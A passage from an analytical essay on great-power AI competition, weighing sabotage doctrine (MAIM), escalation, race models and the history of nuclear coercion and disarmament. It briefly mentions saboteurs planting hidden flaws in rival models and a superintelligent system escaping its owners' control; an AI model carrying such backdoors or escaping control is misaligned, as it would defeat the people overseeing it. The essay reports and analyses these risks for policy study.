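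A developer could also spread its training across many sites or move it into hardened underground ones. Delaney thinks this is possible but expensive, and slow enough that a rival might have time to catch up. He also suggests that a saboteur could plant hidden flaws in a model, or claim to have done so. The model's owners might then be afraid to use it for military purposes, even though it still ran.

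Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project completely. The threat of sabotage would force a determined state to spend money on protection instead of research, and a state that hid its work and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time. In the two-period example, however, a delay only postpones the loss of 70 units, so the state that carried out the sabotage must still catch up, reach an agreement or attack again.

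### Escalation and timing

Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other's laboratories for signs that it was time to attack, and either could misread them. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, while MAIM requires each side to be ready to act first.

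Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so its case is a poor guide to what would happen if one nuclear power bombed another's data centres.

They reply more broadly that the race creates the danger. They argue that frightened states would turn to sabotage anyway, and that agreed warnings and limits would make it less chaotic. This is convincing if the states would have attacked without the doctrine, but if their leaders would otherwise have waited, a standing plan for when and how to attack could make war more likely.

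An attacker might also expect to keep the conflict small. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that cyberattacks and conventional strikes could make it more tempting to attack first, because they seem less likely than nuclear weapons to provoke full retaliation. But the state whose data centres were damaged might not see the attack as limited, especially if they also served its armed forces.

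Timing is just as uncertain. David Abecassis argues that intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. Delaney points out that very slow progress would also undermine MAIM, because rivals could keep up and no one would gain a decisive lead. Preventive sabotage makes sense only between these extremes. Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could prevent the attack. If so, the threat of sabotage gives a developer close to superintelligence a reason to hurry.

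Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he puts the chance that China will delay the American project by at least six months at 60 per cent. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25 per cent that MAIM is correct as a prediction.

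The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that China carries out effective sabotage and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Of the possible outcomes, this is the most likely to lead to war, though it would not necessarily do so. All three inputs are one analyst's judgement. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the 25 per cent to 15, and raising each by ten increases it to 39.

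### Resilience instead of threats

MAIM depends on keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, but RAND researchers have proposed making sabotage less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the AI race or slow it.

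Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" is similar at its core. He would add formal promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence about foreign AI, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

These plans conflict with MAIM over how to build a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists policies for people who favour MAIM, including remote data centres that a rival could sabotage with fewer deaths, and cybersecurity that stops short of the highest level. Frelinger and Mueller would want the opposite, because a rival has less reason to try sabotage that is likely to fail.

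Mueller's 2025 chapter describes the drawbacks of protecting AI against attack. A state has to pay for most of the protection in advance, extra security can slow its own research, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Some attacks on AI are so cheap that even a small chance of success might justify them.

In the two-period example, halving the chance that sabotage works lowers the tolerable risk of war from 25 to 13 per cent. Reducing the chance of a decisive lead from 100 to 30 per cent lowers it further, to 6 per cent. Rideout's military countermeasures may therefore matter more than its protected data centres. If rivals could adopt such countermeasures too, they would have less to fear from an American lead. If the American project were well protected but still threatened to neutralise their arsenals, they would remain afraid and might turn to a larger attack.

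### Whether the race defeats its own purpose

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AGI first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for such a race undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. But a rival that understood this would have a strong reason to attack the project. The leader could avoid an attack only if its rivals failed to see the danger, if it kept a huge project secret, or if its rivals thought they might win the race themselves, in which case the leader's own victory would be uncertain.

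Winning might also be disastrous for the winner. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner too if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people directing it could gain enough power to end democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the others also hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the others do. The only difference between the two can be whether each state prefers mutual restraint to racing while the others hold back.

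| What happens | One state's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Its payoff in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other state races | 0 | 0 |

*Invented numbers.*

With the trust-dilemma payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, and verification could give it that confidence. But under the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, confidence alone would not change its choice, because a state gains by racing even when it knows its rival is holding back.

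The game that states are playing depends on whether winning alone is better for them than shared restraint, once they count the risks of attack, lost control and domestic tyranny. Katzke and Futerman adopt the racers' assumptions without defending them, so anyone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive can reject their conclusion. That doubt would also weaken the military reasons to race, though economic reasons would remain.

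They expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, however, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe believe that military and civilian AI are often impossible to tell apart.

In the RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) first models the United States and China as playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its choice alone, they sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete.

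The result for repeated play is surprising because, in the textbook game, the prospect of later punishment can sustain cooperation. A decisive weapon would weaken that mechanism, since a disarmed state cannot punish anyone. Root's outlook improves only when he includes accumulating dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or AI systems that act against human intentions. These dangers can create conditions for the countries to cooperate to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

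Models like these can show which assumptions lead to sabotage and which to restraint, but not how American or Chinese leaders would rank the outcomes. There has been no known contest over superintelligence to test the models against, so the nearest substitute is a tabletop exercise in which people play the governments. MIRI reports exercises in which the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both projects but halted neither. The sample was small, and the players did not face the risk of a real attack on their cities.

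MIRI also asked in 2025 why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, beyond restricting exports. Mazarr argues that this was because neither government seemed to expect a sudden, decisive loss. American officials assumed they would stay ahead, while Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might even prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. If these beliefs explain the restraint, a sudden breakthrough could end it. In the two-period example, a state would accept four times the risk of nuclear war to stop its rival's lead if it went from 30 per cent confident to certain that the lead would be decisive.

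## The record of nuclear threats and pressure

The nearest historical parallel to an AI lead is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In those four years the United States wanted the Soviet Union to loosen its hold on eastern Europe, accept international control of atomic energy and withdraw its troops from northern Iran, but it obtained only the withdrawal.

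President Harry Truman suggested in his memoirs that a threat to use the bomb had caused that withdrawal. In *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of a book on nuclear coercion, Perkovich (2017) writes that Truman never made such a threat. Elsewhere the monopoly had little visible effect. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more flexible at a conference in London in September 1945, but they made no concessions on Romania or Bulgaria. In 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The Soviet Union ended the blockade eleven months later, after an airlift had kept the city supplied.

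### The Baruch Plan

The main American attempt to win a nuclear concession was an offer made at the United Nations in June 1946. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect all countries, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

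The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had an arsenal. If the United States then delayed the last stage, the Soviet Union would have had neither a bomb nor a veto. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that states first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and settle the details of enforcement later. Under his plan, the United States would have had to give up its advantage without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

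The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The commitment problem explains much of this failure, but perhaps not all of it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he might have rejected any terms that stopped it.

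### Why the United States did not threaten war

Some people in the West wanted to back the offer with force. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to accept international control and be ready to go to war if it refused. He expected Moscow to give way, but thought that if it did not, a war while only the West had atomic bombs would be less terrible than a later war in which both sides had them, which is the reasoning behind preventive attack. Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately urged an ultimatum in 1948 demanding that the Soviets withdraw from eastern Germany.

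The American government never issued such an ultimatum, partly because its lead was much less useful than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. A secret military review in 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The reviewers did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning western Europe. The Soviet army therefore deterred the United States before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

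American officials also thought they had more time. The Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, which was four years after the first Soviet test actually took place. Starting a war also raised moral and political objections, and the public was exhausted from the one that had just ended.

Washington never made the threat during its nuclear monopoly, so no one knows whether it would have worked. But the monopoly shows that a state can have a technology its rival lacks and still be years away from being able to dictate terms. An AI leader might reach that point faster, particularly if its advantage lay in software it could copy, but it would still need enough weapons and sensors.

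### Counting threats: Sechser and Fuhrmann

For the decades since, political scientists have looked for patterns across many disputes. Sechser explains in *Militarized Compellent Threats* (2011) that the datasets they traditionally used did not separate threats meant to deter from threats meant to compel. He therefore compiled a list of 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force, either in words or by actions such as moving troops. He counted a threat as successful if the target complied before the challenger had to use force.

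Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used this list in their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). As Perkovich reports, threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and threats by other states 32 per cent. Nuclear-armed states that threatened a target without nuclear weapons succeeded only 16 per cent of the time. In a separate analysis of 348 territorial disputes, nuclear-armed states won concessions 35 per cent of the time and other states 36 per cent.

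Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear weapons are poorly suited to coercion. First, a nuclear strike is a poor way to seize territory or change a government's policy, and a nuclear state usually has conventional forces better suited to the job. Second, using nuclear weapons for gain would bring a severe political and economic backlash. Third, the target is usually defending something it already has, so it will run more risk than a coercer who wants something new.

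The 20 per cent figure represents ten successes in fifty threats, too small a sample to show that nuclear weapons make coercion harder. If nuclear states had shared the 32 per cent success rate, ten or fewer successes would still occur by chance about one time in twenty. Three of the ten successes are the same event, the withdrawal of Serbian heavy weapons from around Sarajevo, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. The data are better evidence against a large nuclear advantage than for a nuclear disadvantage.

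### Counting crises: Kroenig

Matthew Kroenig (2013) reached the opposite conclusion from a different list. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, he examined 20 crises in which states on both sides had nuclear weapons, to test whether the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its basic goals. In a reply to his critics, *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, he puts the success rate at 53 per cent for states with the larger arsenal and 15 per cent for those with the smaller. At least one state with the larger arsenal achieved its goals in 11 of the 20 crises, and at least one state with the smaller arsenal did so in 4.

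Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority reduces the damage a state would suffer in a nuclear war, so the state can run a higher risk of one. In the earlier calculation of risk tolerance, the AI leader would accept a 9 per cent risk of war. It would accept 17 per cent if a larger arsenal let it destroy enough of the enemy's weapons to reduce its loss in a war from 100 to 50.

In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Charles Glaser raises an objection about the case where each side can destroy the other whatever happens. In that case, having more warheads leaves the loss at about 100 and the tolerance for risk at 9 per cent. On this view, an AI lead would provide leverage by making the leading side less vulnerable, and would add little if it only provided more or better weapons.

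Kroenig's result also depends on how researchers measure superiority. A replication by Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that the result did not hold under other reasonable ways of coding and modelling the data. The political scientist David Logan questioned measuring superiority by total stockpiles, because many warheads are not ready to use. In one year the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads, but barely half were loaded on missiles or aircraft. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* reports that Logan re-ran the analysis and found that superiority was not a significant factor in crisis outcomes.

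The result disappeared when Sechser and Fuhrmann credited each state with its allies' nuclear weapons. Kroenig calls this unreasonable because the United States worked against its own allies, Britain and France, in the Suez crisis of 1956. He says his main findings hold when he excludes every state with a nuclear-armed protector.

### Why the studies disagree

Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones and count only attempts to change the status quo, whereas Kroenig compares larger nuclear arsenals with smaller ones and counts a successful defence as a win. A state that deterred its rivals but failed to compel anyone could therefore do well in Kroenig's data and badly in Sechser and Fuhrmann's. Kroenig's pairs of states look more like an AI leader facing a nuclear-armed rival, but only Sechser and Fuhrmann isolate demands to change the status quo, which is the kind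 of demand disarmament would involve.

Kroenig replies that deterrence and compellence are hard to tell apart in practice. In 1962, for example, the United States was compelling the Soviet Union if the status quo included the missiles already in Cuba, but deterring it if the status quo was a Cuba without them. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley, another scholar of nuclear crises, similarly suggested that some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings may depend on which state they label the challenger.

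Selection is a deeper problem, because states choose which threats to make. Suppose a strong state demands 60 units, a weak state demands 20, and each gets what it demands half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the strong state has won three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states picked the hardest disputes and found no sign that they did, although other scholars have criticised their measure of what was at stake.

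Downes and Glaser (2024) point out in *Compelling with the Bomb?* that a weakly committed target will usually concede before a dispute becomes a nuclear crisis. States that do enter a crisis have already taken each other's arsenals into account and decided to resist anyway, so arsenal size no longer predicts who will win. The exception is a target that did not expect a nuclear threat. It has to reconsider its position suddenly, and may yield if it is at a large nuclear disadvantage.

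For AI, this suggests that a well-known lead would mostly work before any crisis, by discouraging weaker rivals from starting one. A lead that became apparent only during a crisis could be more coercive, if the leader could prove it without showing the target how to respond. Concessions made quietly before any threat would not appear in a list of threats. Downes and Glaser doubt that nuclear weapons have produced many such concessions, because large ones are hard to hide and a target can usually wait to see whether the threat comes.

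*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) attributes the conflicting results partly to differences in how nuclear crises work. An average across crises in which one side might strike first and crises in which neither side would consider it may not accurately describe either kind.

### Ten explicit or implied nuclear threats

Most cases in both datasets involve no nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser found a nuclear threat in only 6 of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 50 threats by nuclear states, and in 17 per cent of Kroenig's cases. By their own count, there have been ten occasions since 1945 on which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use nuclear weapons if refused.

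| Year | Threat by | Target | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Unconditional surrender | Japan surrendered |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal region | They left, very probably for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | Refused |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | Refused |
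| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Removed, with concessions in return |
| 1969 (two threats) | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | The first failed, the second succeeded |
| 1969 | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No effect |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Withdrawn, very probably for other reasons |
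| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | End support for cross-border terrorism, hand over 20 suspects | Slight compliance that did not last |

*Adapted from Downes and Glaser.*

They count Japan, Cuba and the second Soviet threat to China as plausible successes. Even if the ten threats were a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Japan made by far the largest concession, but it had no nuclear weapons and was already losing a total war. The Soviet Union also declared war on it two days after Hiroshima.

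The Soviet threat to China in 1969 more closely resembles an AI leader facing a small nuclear power, because China was far weaker than the Soviet Union and had tested its first bomb only five years earlier. Soviet bombers practised attacks on models of Chinese nuclear facilities, but the exercises had no effect. China returned to the talks after Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a real attack. Sechser and Fuhrmann call this victory "feeble". The Soviet Union had not demanded that China give up its nuclear weapons, and China kept them. Only the threat over Cuba involved a demand to remove nuclear weapons.

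### Cuba, 1962

In the summer and autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach much of the United States. An American spy plane photographed them in October. President John F. Kennedy demanded their removal, imposed a naval blockade and raised American forces to their second-highest level of alert. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

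The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case for nuclear superiority because the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. But the United States also had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba and more at stake in a region close to its own coast. Any of these advantages could have persuaded Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles. Downes and Glaser add that he had expected to install them undetected, so he had not prepared for the crisis that followed.

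Kennedy made concessions too. He publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the missiles left. On the evening of 27 October, his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey within a few months. It did so by April 1963, but both governments kept the deal secret. For years, the public record made the threat look more effective than it was because it left out the agreement to withdraw the Jupiters.

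Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, argue that leaders in this and other crises found superiority irrelevant or a source of dangerous pressure. Their policy report was written to oppose the pursuit of superiority, but some details of the crisis support its argument. Kennedy's larger arsenal did not protect him against the risk that a Soviet submarine would fire a nuclear torpedo. American ships dropped small depth charges to force the submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried such a weapon. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire and another officer talked him out of it.

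The blockade let him apply force without attacking the missiles. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional coercion between nuclear powers, explains that such opportunities are rare because the coercer must use enough force to succeed militarily without provoking nuclear escalation. The target can reduce the amount of force the coercer can safely use by threatening to use nuclear weapons early. AI-enabled conventional forces might win limited battles more reliably, but they would face the same constraint.

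Khrushchev also gave up much less than a state would by disarming. He withdrew newly installed missiles from Cuba but kept the whole Soviet arsenal, so he could still refuse the next demand. After the crisis, a senior Soviet diplomat warned an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. By the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union had about as many long-range missiles as the United States.

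### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran is a test of much heavier pressure on a weaker state. It has no nuclear weapons, so abandoning its programme would not be a nuclear concession in the sense used so far. But by mid-2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Enriching this to the roughly 90 per cent suitable for weapons would take relatively little further work and yield enough for around ten bombs.

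The United States and Iran had held five rounds of talks when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the sixth was due. American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but Iran did not agree to abandon enrichment. It suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where its stockpile of enriched uranium was.

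In 2026 the United States and Iran were at war again. Talks had narrowed to four nuclear issues by about early June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran nuclear deal reportedly saw progress before recent strikes*. Later that month the two sides reached a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Either side could reverse its part, Iran by enriching the diluted uranium again and the United States by reimposing the sanctions.

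According to the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire. The talks later deadlocked over the uranium stockpile. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reports that the United States demanded written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment. Araghchi was willing to discuss the uranium enriched to 60 per cent but refused to send it abroad. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that refusal in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

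Araghchi asked what the point of an agreement would be if the other side violated it two months later and the war resumed. Schelling identified this problem of assurance, and American military superiority makes it worse. The attack during the 2025 negotiations and the collapse of the 2026 ceasefire gave Iran reasons to doubt that compliance would keep it safe, though its leaders also have an interest in blaming the other side for the deadlock.

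Iran had some leverage in the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* reports that President Trump claimed "total control" of the strait and said the US Navy was blockading it. But Iranian officials insisted that ships follow their rules or risk attack. Bombing had set back Iran's nuclear programme but had not produced a settlement, even though Iran could not threaten nuclear retaliation. A nuclear-armed state would have more to lose by disarming and a far more dangerous way to resist.

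### No precedent for disarming a nuclear peer

No state in these cases could reliably destroy a nuclear-armed peer's ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to destroy before 1949. The United States probably came closest in the early 1960s, when Soviet long-range forces were still small and slow to launch. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, sent Kennedy a study of a surprise attack on those forces. The attack looked feasible on paper, but nobody could guarantee that it would destroy every weapon, and Soviet forces aimed at western Europe were a further danger. Kennedy did not order the attack or use the possibility of one to demand Soviet disarmament.

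If AI made such an attack nearly certain to succeed, the low success rates of past nuclear threats would be a weak guide, because most of the later targets could retaliate or had a protector that could. There is only theory for that situation. *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs 2026) uses a game-theoretic model and finds that forces that improve a state's prospects in a first strike may win it better peacetime terms, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

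## The record of nuclear weapons given up, and what AI could add to an offer

South Africa is the only state that has built and controlled nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Libya, North Korea and Iran bargained over programmes that had not yet produced a tested bomb. Those bargains are not nuclear concessions in the sense used here, but they are evidence of what such states ask for and how long promises to them last.

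### South Africa's own bombs

By 1989 South Africa had six complete bombs and parts of a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president that September and soon ordered officials to take them apart. They had finished by July 1991, when South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows only five states to have nuclear weapons. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993.

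No foreign government paid South Africa to give up its bombs or promised to defend the country if it did. Its leaders had built them partly because they feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, but by 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, and some historians suspect that he did not want a black-majority government to inherit the weapons. The decision may not have been a concession, since anyone's threats or offers had so little to do with it. South Africa kept about 220 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, according to later press estimates, and refused American requests to give it up.

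### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads in 1991, more than Britain, France and China combined. Kazakhstan had about 1,400, and Belarus had 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each. Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine might eventually have found a way around the codes, but it had no factories to maintain the warheads, its economy was collapsing, and both Washington and Moscow were pressing it to disarm.

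Ukraine asked for payment for the uranium in the warheads and for help with the cost of dismantling missiles and silos. Its third condition, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Weekend Reads the Budapest Memorandum* (2025), was an assurance that others would respect its sovereignty and borders once it gave up its deterrent.

The first two conditions were fairly easy to meet. In January 1994 Russia agreed to send Ukraine fuel for its nuclear power stations, and the United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling. This was possible partly because the United States had agreed in 1993 to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium over 20 years, diluted for use in power stations, in a deal then valued at about $12 billion. The uranium was equivalent to some 20,000 warheads, which works out at roughly $600,000 per warhead. But Russia had already decided to retire most of these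 weapons, so the deal removed dangerous material without reducing the forces Russia relied on.

The third condition led to the *Budapest Memorandum*, which Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed on 5 December 1994. The three nuclear powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force, economic coercion or nuclear weapons against it. The Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* records that Kazakhstan and Belarus received the same assurances in separate documents.

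Euromaidan Press (2014) points out that the political and economic promises did little more than repeat the United Nations Charter and the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement on European security. The English text uses "assurances", a word American negotiators preferred because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight for Ukraine. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the signatories would seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

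Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The legal force of the Budapest Memorandum is open to dispute. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* says the signatories did not consider the memorandum binding, since no parliament had to ratify it. But the official text, which Ukraine registered with the UN seven months after losing Crimea, lists it as in force from the day it was signed. Even a binding treaty would have needed someone willing to enforce it against Russia.

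Nobody knows whether Ukraine would have been safer had it refused to give up the nuclear weapons on its soil. It gave up the chance to build a deterrent from them, which was worth less than a working deterrent, and trying to take control of them might have provoked a Russian attack. Even so, a government deciding today whether to disarm can see that Russia, one of the guarantors of Ukraine's security, later invaded.

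### Three unfinished programmes

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon. By then North Korea may have had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In return, an American-led consortium would build two power reactors for more than $4 billion, with South Korea and Japan paying most of the cost. The United States would supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. It would also give a formal assurance against nuclear attack and move towards normal relations.

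Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years. But Congress was slow to pay for the oil, construction of the new reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. After American officials confronted it about the enrichment in October 2002, the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its frozen reactor and tested a bomb in 2006.

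Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, but was far from having a weapon. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to hand everything over. The talks began as the United States was about to invade Iraq, so Gaddafi may have agreed partly out of fear, though he had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed his forces during a civil war, and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 bargain had been a way of disarming Libya before attacking it.

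Iran's agreement of July 2015 was the most detailed of the three. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and its stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. It also accepted closer inspection. In return, other governments lifted sanctions and released frozen Iranian money. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could freely use about $50 billion of it. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later, well before the attacks of 2025.

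| State | What it gave up | What others offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six bombs it had built | Nothing specific | It has remained without nuclear weapons |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 inherited warheads | Reactor fuel, dismantling aid, security assurances | Russia broke the assurances after 19 years |
| Kazakhstan, Belarus | Inherited warheads | Similar aid and assurances | Russia has attacked neither; it says it has based weapons in Belarus again since 2023 |
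| North Korea | Plutonium production, temporarily | Two reactors, fuel oil, better relations | Collapsed after eight years |
| Libya | Early enrichment programme | End of sanctions and isolation | NATO helped to overthrow Gaddafi after seven years |
| Iran | Most enrichment capacity, for limited periods | Sanctions relief | The United States withdrew after less than three years |

### What the disarming states wanted

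Security seems to have mattered more than money to the states that had actual weapons. De Klerk acted when the danger to South Africa receded, and received no payment. Euromaidan Press says Ukraine's leaders cared far more about the political and economic assurances than about the promise of UN action after a nuclear attack. Money still mattered, since Ukraine would not have signed without the fuel.

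Libya and Iran fit this pattern less well. Both mainly wanted relief from sanctions, and neither obtained a promise of protection. An economic offer may therefore be enough to stop a programme that is still years from producing a bomb, but such an offer has never persuaded a state to hand over bombs it had built and could use.

Several of these bargains also followed political change at home. De Klerk was a new president with plans to end apartheid, Ukraine was a new country, and Iranians had elected Hassan Rouhani in 2013 after he campaigned on easing sanctions. But Gaddafi had ruled for 34 years when he gave up his programme. The sample is tiny, and four of its seven states disarmed as the Cold War was ending, when much else was changing too. Even so, outside offers have mostly helped leaders who already had their own reasons to accept them.

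In the earlier bargaining example, a state had to be 87.5 per cent confident that its rival would keep its word before it would disarm. What later happened to Ukraine and Libya makes that confidence harder to reach. So does the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement, in which a new president abandoned his predecessor's promise.

### A share of AI's benefits

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) contains the best-known proposal for combining an AI threat with an AI offer. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI by securing its chip supply, building quickly and keeping the necessary equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI for "robust military superiority (the stick)" and share AI's benefits, "the carrot", with a growing group of countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy.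 He hopes its remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries nuclear technology for civilian use. That precedent is mixed. Canada gave India a research reactor in the same spirit, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

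Amodei does not ask anyone to give up nuclear weapons. He asks rivals to "give up competing with democracies", which could include an arms limit, but he does not say that it does. A rival could accept the bargain on AI and still keep every warhead.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Amodei writes that he is "not totally sure" nuclear deterrence would hold against very powerful AI. Such AI might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An aggressor might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate. Or it might attack with drones and gamble that its victim would not respond with nuclear weapons. Amodei acknowledges that none of this may be feasible. He does not estimate how likely it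 is or offer technical evidence for it.

He worries in that essay that democracies might be the targets. He advises those with nuclear weapons to make them more secure, and does not propose using AI to disarm China or Russia. But a Chinese or Russian planner could read the same passage as a warning that an American lead might threaten their own submarines. The coalition's military superiority would then make its offer of shared prosperity look more like terms of surrender.

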